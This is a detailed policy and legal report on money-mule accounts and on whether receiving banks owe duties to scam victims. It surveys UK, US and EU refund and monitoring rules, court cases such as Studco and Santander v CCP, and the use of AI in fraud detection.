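### What banks can tell one another

When one bank removes a mule, other banks will know only if it tells them. The FCA's 2025 review found that 25 UK firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database. One firm reported just 6%. The database belongs to Cifas, a non-profit with more than 750 members, and joining is voluntary.

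One reason for the gap is the standard of proof. To record somebody as a mule, a firm needs evidence that the person knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. This rule protects people whom criminals have deceived, but it also stops a bank from using the database to warn others about an account it only suspects. Some firms share suspicions in a more limited way through other databases.

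The standard does not explain all the missing reports, because the FCA thought that nearly a third of the unreported cases it sampled had enough evidence to meet it. Firms were also slow to use what others had reported. Only one of the firms reviewed checked its existing customers against the database in real time. Another did not notice a new fraud marker on a customer for more than two years.

India is building a shared system that would let banks act on suspicion sooner. Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*, reports that six banks had joined a registry of suspected mules, which they can search when somebody applies for an account. The next phase would give banks a live risk score for both the payer and the payee. A bank could let a low-risk payment through, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one further. Because the banks share information, a customer wrongly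 listed by one could have trouble at all the others.

A payment system may be able to help banks find illicit accounts without receiving customers' names. In Project Hertha, the payment system received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of the account holders' identities. It gave each bank risk scores to combine with the bank's own records. The banks found 44% of the illicit accounts by themselves and 49% with the scores. For criminal patterns missing from the training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%.

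That gain is modest, and it was measured on simulated crimes in a dataset without business accounts. The project did not examine the legal questions, but it warned that a sharing scheme must avoid tipping off suspects. It also found that the models needed feedback from the banks about which flags had proved correct.

### What AI changes for criminals and banks

The BIS Innovation Hub notes that generative AI can forge electronic documents and help with impersonation scams. Forged documents mainly weaken the checks a bank makes when someone opens an account. They can support a synthetic identity, which mixes real and invented details. The supposed customer does not exist, so the bank will not receive a complaint from that person about the account.

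A forged passport does not hide the rapid movement of stolen money through an account. Software could make that pattern less obvious, for instance by buying groceries during the quiet period or splitting a large sum among dozens of accounts. Simple rules about speed and size would be the first to become less effective. Links between accounts would also become more useful to the bank, since the criminals still have to bring the money together somewhere.

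Signs that software is operating an account are becoming harder to interpret. Inhumanly fast and regular activity, which a bank might once have treated as suspicious, could now come from an AI agent doing legitimate work, such as paying invoices for the small business in Abbasova's example. The bank would need to know which agents its customers have authorised, and even then an outsider might have taken one over.

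The evidence on how AI helps banks is better. OCBC uses a language model to explain to analysts in plain English why its scoring system flagged a customer. The analysts said this made alerts easier to sort. The bank runs the model on its own hardware to keep customer data within the bank. In a trial on 20 confirmed mule cases, the model it chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The three models tested sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had contributed to a customer's score, occasionally by ten times. OCBC's analysts make the final decision, but a fluent, mistaken explanation could still influence them.

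Newer models may also be better at detecting unfamiliar tactics. In Project Hertha, a deep-learning model raised the payment system's accuracy score on patterns it had not been trained to find, from 0.10 to 0.23, which is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of these three studies identifies which mule accounts criminals opened with AI-forged documents or ran with software, so they cannot show whether banks are keeping up with these methods.

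### When the bank freezes the wrong account

Thailand froze too many accounts in September 2025. The authorities had been tracing stolen money and freezing every account it touched, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). If a mule buys lunch with stolen money, some of it ends up with the stallholder, whose account could then be frozen. Shop owners, street vendors and workers found they could not use their accounts, and people queued at cash machines because they feared they would be next. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* reports that an average of 10,000 accounts a week were flagged that month.

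A freeze can stop a small trader from working. A durian and seafood seller in Khon Kaen told The Phuket News that 70–80% of daily sales came by bank transfer, and that buying stock would be impossible without the account. The freezes also harmed people whose own accounts were never frozen. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusually high withdrawals to public worry about the freezes.

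Thai banks promised to release innocent customers' money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. They would also hold only the suspicious amount and notify the customer, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). To clear an account, officials check whether its activity is normal and whether its owner is on a police or money-laundering watchlist, according to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure*.

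Wrong flags may also affect some groups more than others. At OCBC, the customer's age affected the score more than any other measure, and the model flagged older people disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules. That might justify using age as a clue, but an honest pensioner is then more likely to face an investigation than a younger customer who behaves the same way. The bank leaves gender and ethnicity out of the model and says its use of age and geography needs regular review.

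India has drafted a procedure for freezes after its Supreme Court ordered the central bank to write one in August 2026. It would apply to commercial banks and urban cooperative banks, as Trivedi (2026), in *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*, explains. A bank would have to hold a suspected mule transaction at once and tell the customer why. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) sets out what happens next:

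- The customer has 20 days to explain the transaction, and the bank must decide within 10 days of receiving the explanation.
- If the explanation satisfies the bank, it must lift the hold immediately. If not, it must refer the case to the police.
- If the authorities do not order the hold to continue within 30 days of the referral, the bank must lift it. Without such an order, no hold can last more than 60 days.

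The draft treats freezing a whole account as a last resort. But it covers flagged transactions as small as ₹1,000 (roughly $10), so a detector that is usually wrong could still inconvenience many people. A stallholder who sent in her explanation on the first day might wait another ten days for the bank's decision. The Thai banks' target is one working day. The central bank has proposed that the rules take effect in April 2027.

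## Does a receiving bank owe anything to a victim who is not its customer?

A bank may be able to spot a mule account and still owe the victims nothing. The UK's refund scheme for authorised push payment (APP) scams excludes larger businesses and international transfers, as the law firm RPC notes in *Payment fraud*. Victims outside the scheme, and those who lost more than its limit, must rely on the general law. In England, that law gives them very little recourse against the receiving bank. US law mostly protects the bank unless it knew that the name and account number on the payment belonged to different people.

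### A bank must do what its customer tells it

English courts start from the bank's contract with its own customer. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, which the couple thought were "safe accounts". They gave the instructions in person at a branch, and Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments to check that she wanted to go ahead. She later sued Barclays, arguing that it should have refused to make them because it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding her.

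The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). If the account holds enough money, the bank must carry out a clear instruction promptly, however unwise the payment.

Mrs Philipp had relied on the Quincecare duty, named after a 1992 case about a company chairman who drew on the company's account for his own dishonest purposes. Under that duty, a bank must make inquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for the customer is stealing from the customer. Customers do not authorise their agents to steal from them, so the instruction may not really be the customer's. Mrs Philipp had given the instruction herself, so Barclays had no reason to doubt that it was hers.

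A hijacked AI agent does not fit clearly on either side of that distinction. In Abbasova's invoice case, neither the owner nor a dishonest employee told the owner's bank to pay the fraudster. The Supreme Court did not have to consider a payment ordered by software.

The court left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should share the losses from scams. But it allowed Mrs Philipp to pursue a narrower claim. She had reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, and Barclays did not try to recall the money until 31 May. Arguably, the bank should have asked her immediately whether she wanted it to try, an obligation lawyers call the retrieval duty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Finds "Retrieval Duty" Arguable Against Sending Bank* (2025) reports another case in which a judge thought the duty might exist. But RPC notes that claims against Starling Bank and Revolut ended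 before a court could settle the question.

### Asking the receiving bank to get the money back

CCP Graduate School tried to extend the retrieval duty to the receiving bank. In September and October 2016, a fraudster tricked the school into making 15 payments, totalling £415,909.67, from its NatWest account to a company's account at Santander. By the end of 20 October only £5.39 remained.

Some of the money had moved on to Lloyds, which alerted Santander the following day. Santander stopped the account at 10.17 that morning. NatWest reported the fraud on CCP a day later. Santander then gave Lloyds an indemnity, a promise to cover Lloyds if blocking the money made it liable to its own customer. Banks offer these indemnities voluntarily, and here they helped recover only about £10,700.

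CCP argued that if a sending bank might have to try to recover the money, the bank that held the thief's account should not be excused, because it had more control over the money. CCP said banks could pass an indemnity from one to the next until they reached the money. It also saw no conflict with Santander's duty to its own customer, arguing that once Santander knew the customer was a fraudster, it had to act against the fraud. The judge who first heard the case thought the argument strong enough to go to trial.

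In *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Eady disagreed and threw out the claim in the High Court. She explained that any duty to retrieve money comes from the bank's contract with its customer, which requires the bank to find out what the customer wants and act on it. CCP had no contract with Santander.

CCP had no claim in negligence either. English courts rarely hold anyone liable for failing to prevent harm that somebody else causes. One exception is for a person with special control over the danger, but Eady held that a bank does not have control over a fraudster just because the fraudster is its customer. When the money left, Santander's only obligation was to follow its customer's instructions.

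She also thought the duty would be unworkable. A bank would have to decide quickly whether a stranger's accusation was true, then pursue the money through other banks against its own customer's instructions. The banks' voluntary indemnities did not show that they had a legal duty to help, and Parliament had already created a refund scheme.

A duty to victims would conflict with the bank's duty to its customer, which is a serious problem because accusations and fraud alerts are often wrong. A bank that disobeys a customer's instruction because of a reasonable but mistaken suspicion breaches its contract, unless the contract provides otherwise. If it owed a duty to victims, it could also be liable for carrying out an instruction that turned out to be part of a fraud.

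Eady's point about control is less convincing. Santander stopped the account within hours of the warning from Lloyds, and a bank may refuse a payment that would involve a money-laundering offence. A receiving bank can therefore act against a fraudster's account, even though it owes the victim no duty to do so. The case was also a poor test of the idea, because the money had gone before anyone warned Santander. But Eady made clear that CCP would have lost on the law even if the timing had been in dispute.

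Other rulings support this conclusion. In 2022, the Privy Council held that a bank owes no duty of care to a third party even if it knows that the money in its customer's account belongs to that person. In *Larsson v Revolut* (2024), the victim was himself a Revolut customer and had paid money into five other Revolut accounts, but the judge held that his being a customer made no difference.

### Suing in the name of the fraudster's company

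There appears to have been no appeal in the Santander case. Another couple's attempt to get around the rule almost succeeded. The Court of Appeal's *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026) concerns a fraudster who used a stolen identity to set up a company, RND, and open accounts for it with Moorwand, an e-money firm. A Moorwand employee thought RND's utility bill looked fake, but there is no evidence that anyone asked for another. In July 2017 the Hamblins paid £160,000 into one of the accounts for a bogus investment. Most of it was gone within ten days, including some spent on Bitcoin and £34,500 paid to a watch dealer.

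RND was Moorwand's customer, although the Hamblins were not. The Hamblins had the dissolved company restored to the register and sued on its behalf, arguing that the fraudster had stolen from RND by emptying its account and that Moorwand owed RND the Quincecare duty. The High Court agreed in 2025 and ordered Moorwand to put the £160,000 back in RND's account.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 July 2026. It held that the trial judge was entitled to find that Moorwand had no reason to suspect theft from RND. Lord Justice Foxton called that finding favourable to Moorwand. He indicated that he would also have upheld the opposite finding if the High Court judge had been free to decide the point afresh. A similar claim might therefore succeed before a different trial judge.

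The Quincecare duty is poorly suited to this kind of fraud. An expert witness thought the payments should have made Moorwand suspect money laundering, but saw no sign that anyone was stealing from RND. With many mule accounts, a bank may similarly have strong evidence that the account is handling stolen money but no sign that anyone is robbing the account holder. The duty is also hard to apply to an individual mule who operates her own account because, like Mrs Philipp, she gives the instructions herself.

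If such a claim did succeed, the victims' own carelessness would not reduce the payout, although it could in a negligence claim. But CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors* reports that the litigation cost about £1 million, over six times the sum at stake. A small business owner who has lost a few hundred pounds could not sensibly bring such a claim.

Some victims have instead claimed in unjust enrichment, arguing that the receiving firm gained at their expense. RPC's *Creative thinking in payments claims* describes *Terna v Revolut*, in which Revolut argued that it had gained nothing because it owed the incoming money to its customer, the fraudster. The High Court refused to strike out the claim, which allowed it to continue but did not establish that Revolut had to pay.

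### Four payments and a warning nobody read

American states have adopted a shared set of commercial rules, the Uniform Commercial Code. Section 4A-207 covers payments in which the payee's name and account number belong to different people. The bank that holds the account may rely on the number unless it has actual knowledge of the mismatch, and it does not have to check for one.

The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) shows how much protection this gives. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018, scammers who had hacked Studco's email sent it new bank details for Olympic. Studco then made four payments, totalling $558,868.71, to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payments named "Olympic Steel Inc" as the recipient, but the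 account number belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a property business.

In each deposit report, the credit union's software included a warning that the name on the payment did not contain "Taylor". But the software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, some about only a missing initial, and did not send them to anyone. No employee had read the warnings about Taylor's account by 21 November, when Studco's president told the credit union about the scam.

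Studco won at trial in 2023. The judge relied on another part of the Code, which treats an organisation as knowing information from the time due diligence would have brought it to the person handling the transaction. In *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025) describe this as, in practice, a "knew or should have known" standard.

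The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in March 2025. It held that the due-diligence provision governs when knowledge takes effect and does not change what knowledge means. Since section 4A-207 doesn't require a bank to compare names, the credit union did not need a procedure to compare them.

The court also thought it fair that Studco bear the loss, because it had dealt with the impostor and missed several clues. The emails came from Olysteel.net instead of Olysteel.com, and a steel company in Ohio had supposedly moved its account to a local credit union in Virginia. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025 and gave no reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

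### The risk of reading the alerts

Under section 4A-207, a bank that reads its mismatch warnings may face liability that a bank that ignores them avoids, as the law firm Katten suggested in the title of its note on the case, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. Suppose two banks use the same name-matching software. At one, a clerk reads on Monday that a payment meant for Olympic Steel went into Lesa Taylor's account. If the bank accepts another such payment on Tuesday, a court could find that it knew about the mismatch. The other bank files its warnings unread and accepts both payments without liability under that section.

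A bank that reads its alerts can protect itself by rejecting the second payment, but it must pay people to read them, and it takes on extra risk when they misunderstand an alert or deal with it too late. Federal rules against money laundering require American banks to monitor accounts for suspicious activity, so they cannot ignore every alert. However, Section 4A-207 gives them no reason to look for mismatched names.

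Judge James Wynn agreed with the result in Studco but not with all the reasoning. He thought the credit union might have learned of the mismatch by accident. On 25 October 2018, Taylor tried to send two payments overseas, which triggered a sanctions alert. A compliance manager opened an investigation and looked at the account's history. The credit union then accepted two more payments from Studco, worth more than $150,000.

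Wynn thought a court could infer that an employee had seen the earlier warnings by then. The manager had kept no record of the investigation, though he agreed that keeping one would have been best practice. The investigation therefore brought the credit union closest to liability, and the missing record made it harder to prove what anyone there knew.

Wynn would still have rejected the claim. In his view, a victim can recover only from her own bank, which must then recover from the bank that held the account. Nearly every court he cited on the point agreed. Under that approach, even an employee's clear knowledge would not let Studco sue the credit union directly.

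The main argument for section 4A-207 is that it keeps payments fast. The network that carried Studco's payments handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, and banks process them by account number without anyone reading the names. The Fourth Circuit feared that payments would stall if staff had to investigate every minor mismatch in a name. At two minutes each, a thousand warnings a day would take about 33 hours of work, a heavy burden for a local credit union. Clear rules also help banks predict their losses, insure against them and set prices.

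This is a good argument against making people read every warning, but a weaker one against automatic checks. Software could ignore a missing initial and still hold a payment meant for "Olympic Steel Inc" when the account belongs to Lesa Taylor. The UK's Confirmation of Payee shows that banks can compare names automatically. An automatic check would still delay some honest payments and miss a fraudster who had opened an account in the supplier's name.

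### Does an AI system's alert count as knowledge?

Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, an alert does not give a bank knowledge until an employee learns what is in it. Wynn agreed that an individual at the bank must know about the mismatch. That reasoning did not depend on the software's accuracy, so a modern AI system that correctly identified Taylor as a mule would not by itself give the bank knowledge.

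That could give a bank a legal reason to stop having people review alerts. If an American bank let an AI system investigate and close its alerts, a job OCBC leaves to analysts, it might have no employee whose knowledge a victim could point to. Studco did not involve such a system, and a court might be reluctant to reward a bank for that arrangement.

Timing is another obstacle for victims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Passing the Fraud Loss Hot Potato* (2023) explains that courts have generally asked what the bank knew when it credited the account, so later fraud alerts don't count. Electronic payments are credited almost instantly. An AI system that scores payments before the bank credits them would remove that difficulty, but in the Fourth Circuit's view an employee would still have to know.

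Before the Studco appeal, Judge Nora Barry Fischer of the Western District of Pennsylvania took a broader view of knowledge in *Elkin Valley Baptist Church v. PNC Bank, N.A. and F.N.B. Corporation* (2024). The church had sent $793,876.10 to a PNC account that it thought belonged to its builder, and got back only $17,939. It alleged that PNC's automated monitoring had already flagged the account as suspicious. Fischer held that PNC could plausibly have "known" of the mismatch, because a bank must take reasonable steps to pass information to the people handling its transactions. She expected the question to become more important as banks adopted AI.

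The ruling gives limited support for treating alerts as knowledge. Fischer was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the church's allegations were true. She also found the Studco trial decision helpful, which the Fourth Circuit reversed six months later. But Fourth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in Pennsylvania, so those courts could still adopt the broader view.

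A bank does not necessarily have a duty to use the fraud-detection measures it has. ABA Banking Journal describes *Hegira v. Fifth Third*, in which Hegira, a fraud victim, complained that the bank had failed to use such measures. The court rejected the claim because the bank and Hegira had never agreed to make them part of their security procedure.

Lawyers expect more disputes over records of how banks handled fraud alerts. Gilfix and Gicqueau suggest in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may affect claims over the financial exploitation of older people. A record that an analyst saw a high fraud score and released the payment anyway would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than anything Studco had.

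English courts have not decided whether the Quincecare duty applies to payments that no person handles, or whether a firm must monitor such payments with an algorithm. The Court of Appeal declined to decide either question in Moorwand, because people had handled the payments in the leading cases and nobody had established whether Moorwand's payments were automatic.

An unread alert could matter more in England, because the Quincecare test is whether the bank had reasonable grounds for suspicion, which may not depend on what any employee actually knew. The bank would still owe that duty only to its own customer. CMS advises payment firms to make sure that staff escalate and resolve internal warnings, but under the Studco ruling a bank is less likely to be liable if nobody reads them.

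## Which rules make receivers prevent scams or share the losses?

English and American courts leave most scam victims without a claim against the bank that received their money. Any duty on that bank to prevent scams or share the losses therefore has to come from legislation or a regulator's rules. The UK, the United States, the EU, Singapore and Australia have each designed such rules, which differ even on which scams they cover.

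### United Kingdom: the two banks split the refund

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England wrote a matching one for CHAPS, which is used for large or urgent transfers such as house purchases. Many sending banks already refunded their customers under an earlier voluntary code, but the compulsory scheme made the receiving bank pay as well.

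The scheme protects individuals, some charities and microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Both accounts must be in the UK. The owner in Abbasova's invoice case would probably meet the definition of a microenterprise, but it is unsettled whether a payment by her AI agent would count.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a builder persuades a homeowner to send £10,000 to a mule account. Her claim goes through four steps:

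1. She reports the scam to her own bank. The bank may reject a claim that arrives more than 13 months after her last payment to the fraudster.
2. Her bank investigates. It normally has five business days to pay her. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but it must decide within 35 business days.
3. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, as an insurer would. If it deducts the full amount, she receives £9,900.
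4. Her bank collects half of that, £4,950, from the bank that held the mule account.

The homeowner does not need a legal claim of her own against the receiving bank. CCP Graduate School lacked such a claim in its case against Santander. The receiving bank owes its half even if it was careful, and it must accept another firm's decision on whether the claim was valid.

Her bank can refuse the refund if it shows that she failed to meet the consumer standard of caution through gross negligence, meaning a very high degree of carelessness. An ordinary mistake is not enough. According to Frontier Economics, the standard expects her to take account of relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. A homeowner who clicked past a standard pop-up warning would probably still get her money. She might not if her bank had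 phoned to tell her that this particular builder was a fraudster and she had paid anyway. The bank cannot apply the standard or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder to protect herself from the scam.

The rules require reimbursement of at most £85,000 per claim, so a receiving bank's compulsory share never exceeds £42,500. This cap rarely matters for Faster Payments, where it covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full. The industry figures that Frontier Economics cites for 2025 imply an average loss of roughly £1,000 per scam. The cap matters far more for CHAPS, where fewer than 200 scams took £17.6 million, an average of more than £88,000 each.

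The excess has the opposite effect, taking a larger share of small losses. A victim who lost £300 could get back only £200. Banks are allowed to waive the excess or pay more than £85,000, and some do. Two people who fall for the same scam can therefore receive different amounts depending on where they bank.

Some losses fall outside the scheme. If the builder was real but did poor work, the homeowner has a civil dispute with him, and the banks owe nothing. The scheme also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts, unless she did not control the second one. A fraudster can keep a loss outside the scheme by persuading a victim to open her own exchange account, pay money into it and send the cryptocurrency on from there.

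The 50% share falls on the bank that took the victim's payment. A bank that holds only a second-generation mule account pays no part of the refund, although criminals may gather the proceeds there. The social network that showed the victim a fake advertisement and the telephone company that carried the fraudster's call also pay nothing under the scheme. Frontier Economics considers the weak incentives outside banking an important limit on what the policy can achieve.

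### United States: a duty to look, with no refund

The American rule requires receiving banks to look for signs of fraud in incoming payments, but doesn't make them pay for the losses. It was written by Nacha, which sets the rules for the ACH network, the one Studco used to send its four payments to the wrong account. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the duty applied from 20 March 2026 to banks that had received at least 10 million ACH payments in 2023, and from 19 June to all others. In practice, the second date was Monday 22 June, because the 19th was a public holiday.

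Nacha's rules require each bank to have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify suspicious payments and to review them at least once a year. A bank can concentrate on the riskiest payments and exempt those with very low risk, but it cannot conclude that it needs no monitoring. A May 2023 draft would have required a "commercially reasonable" detection system. Nacha dropped both that phrase and the requirement for a system, which gives small banks more freedom and makes it harder to say when a bank is monitoring too little.

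The rule covers unauthorised payments and payments made under "false pretenses", where a fraudster misrepresents who they are, whom they represent or who owns the account. This includes payments to fraudsters posing as suppliers or chief executives, but not payments to shops that sell non-existent goods. The UK scheme can cover those if the sale was a fraud from the start.

Nacha suggests looking at the account's age, its usual balance and how quickly payments arrive. One of its examples is a business-to-business payment into a consumer's account. Studco's payments into Lesa Taylor's account would have fitted that description.

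A receiving bank that finds a suspicious payment can delay access to the money, contact the sending bank or return the payment with a code that marks it as questionable. But it does not have to check payments before crediting the account. Nacha accepts that earlier monitoring offers the best chance of stopping fraud, yet a bank could comply by reviewing payments afterwards, when a mule who moves money within minutes would usually be gone.

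Nacha's rule does not entitle the victim to anything. It expressly does not change how the Uniform Commercial Code divides losses, and it creates a duty only to Nacha, which can enforce it through its existing procedures. If the rule had applied in 2018, the credit union might have broken it by leaving its warnings unread, but Studco would still have borne the loss. Federal law requires banks to refund consumers for most electronic transfers they did not authorise, but generally not for transfers that a fraudster tricked the consumer into making.

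The new duty is also in tension with the Fourth Circuit's ruling. Nacha wants banks to examine suspicious payments, but under that ruling a bank risks liability if its staff read its alerts. A cautious bank would examine its alerts and return doubtful payments quickly, but one that expected little enforcement from Nacha might prefer to do the minimum.

### European Union: refunds when the fraudster poses as the bank

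The EU has agreed on rules that go further than Nacha's, but they are not yet law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on the EU Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. A parliamentary committee backed the rules on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

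If Parliament approves the text, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on checking the payee's name will apply after 27 months. If publication follows in January 2027, most of the duties would begin in October or November 2028.

Under the final compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a payment that a fraudster starts or alters without the customer's consent counts as unauthorised, and her bank generally has to refund it. For payments she orders herself, the main new right applies only when the fraudster pretends to be her bank.

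The fraudster must also have used a channel that belongs, or appears to belong, to that bank, such as its telephone number, email address, website or app, or a convincing copy of the website or app. For example, if a criminal clones a bank adviser's voice, makes the bank's number appear on the victim's phone and persuades her to transfer €10,000, the bank owes her the full amount, with no cap and no excess. A call using the same cloned voice from an unrelated mobile number would be much harder to fit within the rule's wording.

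The customer must tell her bank without undue delay once she discovers the fraud, and no later than 18 months after the payment. She must also report it to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that she took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but her failure to answer its questions does not count as proof.

The right protects consumers only, so the owner of a small business could not use it. It also would not help a consumer who paid a fake builder, a romance fraudster or someone posing as the police. Hogan Lovells explains that in April 2024 Parliament wanted to cover the impersonation of any relevant public or private body, but the Council did not support that.

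According to its preamble, the regulation has a narrow scope because refunding every scam would cost banks too much and might make customers less careful. The cost is real, but the worry about carelessness has less support. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected the level of APP fraud reported under the much broader UK scheme. Member states may give consumers more generous refund rights.

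The sending bank refunds its customer, but unlike in the UK, the receiving bank does not automatically owe half. The sending bank can recover its money if its liability is attributable to another payment firm, so it may have to show what the receiving bank did wrong. A British bank can claim the receiving bank's half without showing fault.

### What an EU receiving bank must do

The EU Payment Services Regulation requires both banks to monitor payments for fraud. The receiving bank has to do so before its customer can use the money, which is earlier than Nacha requires. What happens next depends on how strong the evidence is:

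- If the bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it may withhold the money and return it to the sending bank.
- If those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible", it must withhold and return the money. If it fails to do so, the payer does not bear the loss, and the receiving bank has the burden of proving that it complied.

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a summary of the November 2025 agreement, describes the duty more broadly, saying that the receiving bank "will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious". Part of the difference comes from a separate EU money-laundering regulation, which requires banks to refrain from carrying out suspicious transactions. A bank with reasonable suspicions may therefore have to hold a payment under the money-laundering rules, while the payments regulation lets it choose whether to send the money back.

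The preamble describes the threshold for a compulsory return as strong, consistent and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. A mismatched name or an unusual payment is not enough by itself, even for the weaker kind of suspicion. A software score would rarely be enough either, since most of the accounts a detector flags can turn out to belong to honest customers. A clearer case would be an account opened last week that two other banks have already reported and that is now receiving a third stranger's "deposit" on the same flat.

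Legislators set the threshold there to discourage banks from shutting out customers who merely look risky. That protects people like the Thai stallholders whose accounts banks froze. It also means many victims will depend on a bank's willingness to return money when it has the power but no obligation to do so.

A victim's bank must refund her in full if it cannot show her that both it and the receiving bank monitored the payment. If the receiving bank failed to monitor it, that bank must reimburse the victim's bank. This rule covers any type of fraud, and its wording refers to payers in general, so it could help businesses as well as consumers.

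The rule gives the receiving bank a strong reason to keep records, because a missing record like the one in the Studco case could cost the bank the whole payment.

But a bank that monitored a payment and failed to notice the scam does not owe a refund under this provision, so liability depends heavily on what counts as monitoring. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, will draft technical standards for it. Until those exist, it is hard to tell whether a few crude rules about speed and size would be enough.

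Software will have to make most of these decisions for instant payments in euros, because the money must arrive within ten seconds and a receiving bank that refuses a payment must notify the sending bank within that time. The preamble encourages banks to make full use of artificial intelligence in their monitoring.

The regulation also limits the data receiving banks can use. It lets the sending bank process information about the payer's device and login session. The list for the receiving bank includes the payee's details and account history, the payer's name and warnings from other banks, but it does not mention device data, which can reveal a mule herder. The receiving bank might still be able to use device data under money-laundering law, or when the mule sends the money on, because it is then the sending bank. It would be strange if it could not use the same data a few minutes earlier,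 when the money arrives.

Banks will have to share data about suspected fraud with one another, whereas sharing through the UK's National Fraud Database is voluntary. To protect honest customers, the regulation forbids banks from closing an account solely because of another bank's warning and requires them to assess the warning themselves.

### When an EU bank can recover from a platform

The EU scheme's recourse clause extends further beyond banking than any other part of the scheme. It lets a bank that has refunded a customer recover the money from an online platform. The clause builds on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content. That act gives companies that host other people's content a safe harbour, which frees them from liability if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that a host must act quickly to remove illegal content once it knows about it.

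Suppose a criminal advertises a copy of a bank's website on a social network. The bank reports the advertisement, and the network leaves it up. A week later a customer clicks on it and types in her login details, and the criminal uses them to take €10,000 from her account. The claims then run as follows:

1. The customer claims €10,000 from her bank, which must refund it as an unauthorised payment.
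2. The bank shows that the advertisement was illegal, that the network knew about it and failed to act quickly, and that the advertisement gave rise to the payment.
3. The network compensates the bank for the €10,000.

A formal notice is the easiest way to prove what the network knew, but it may not be the only way. According to the preamble, a host can also lose its protection against damages claims if it was aware of facts from which a diligent business would have recognised the illegality. The regulation does not require platforms to search for such facts, so the first victim of a new advertisement may have paid before the network knew anything. Her bank would then probably have to bear the cost of the refund. Banks must report fraudulent content to the host without undue delay, which mainly helps protect people who see it later.

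A more serious gap in the clause is that a bank can recover only the refunds it owes for unauthorised payments and for the impersonation of banks. The City of London Police describe a victim who invested because of a fake celebrity video. Under the EU rules, her bank would normally owe her nothing for a payment she ordered herself, so it would have nothing to recover from the platform. If it did have to refund her because one of the banks had failed to monitor the payment, the clause would not cover that refund. In both cases, the bank could not use the clause to recover money from the platform even if the platform had ignored many reports about the video.

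A different provision requires the largest platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for evidence of authorisation. They must make their best efforts to check that evidence, for instance against public registers, and refuse advertisers who provide none. This could stop a crude investment scam before anyone sees it, but a criminal who copies a genuine firm's registration number might still get past an automated check.

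Telephone and messaging companies have lighter obligations. They must take measures against faked caller numbers and email addresses, and set up channels for exchanging information with banks. The recourse clause does not cover them, so a bank seeking compensation from a telephone company must find a basis for its claim in national law.

### Singapore: the bank is first in line

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has been in force since 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (the central bank) and the country's telecoms regulator issued it as guidelines. It covers a type of fraud that the UK scheme leaves out, in which the victim follows a link to a fake website and enters her login details, and a thief uses them to make payments she did not authorise. The framework does not apply if she orders the payment herself.

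For qualifying losses, the framework sets no cap and assigns responsibility in an order often called a waterfall. Suppose a thief takes S$10,000 after sending a fake text message. If the victim's bank broke any of its listed duties, it pays the full S$10,000, even if the telecoms company broke one too. If the bank complied and the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss, though she can still take her complaint to a dispute-resolution centre.

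The duties are specific enough to check against a log:

- After someone activates a new digital security token, the bank must wait at least 12 hours before allowing high-risk changes to the account.
- It must send instant alerts about outgoing payments and give customers a way to block their own accounts at any hour.
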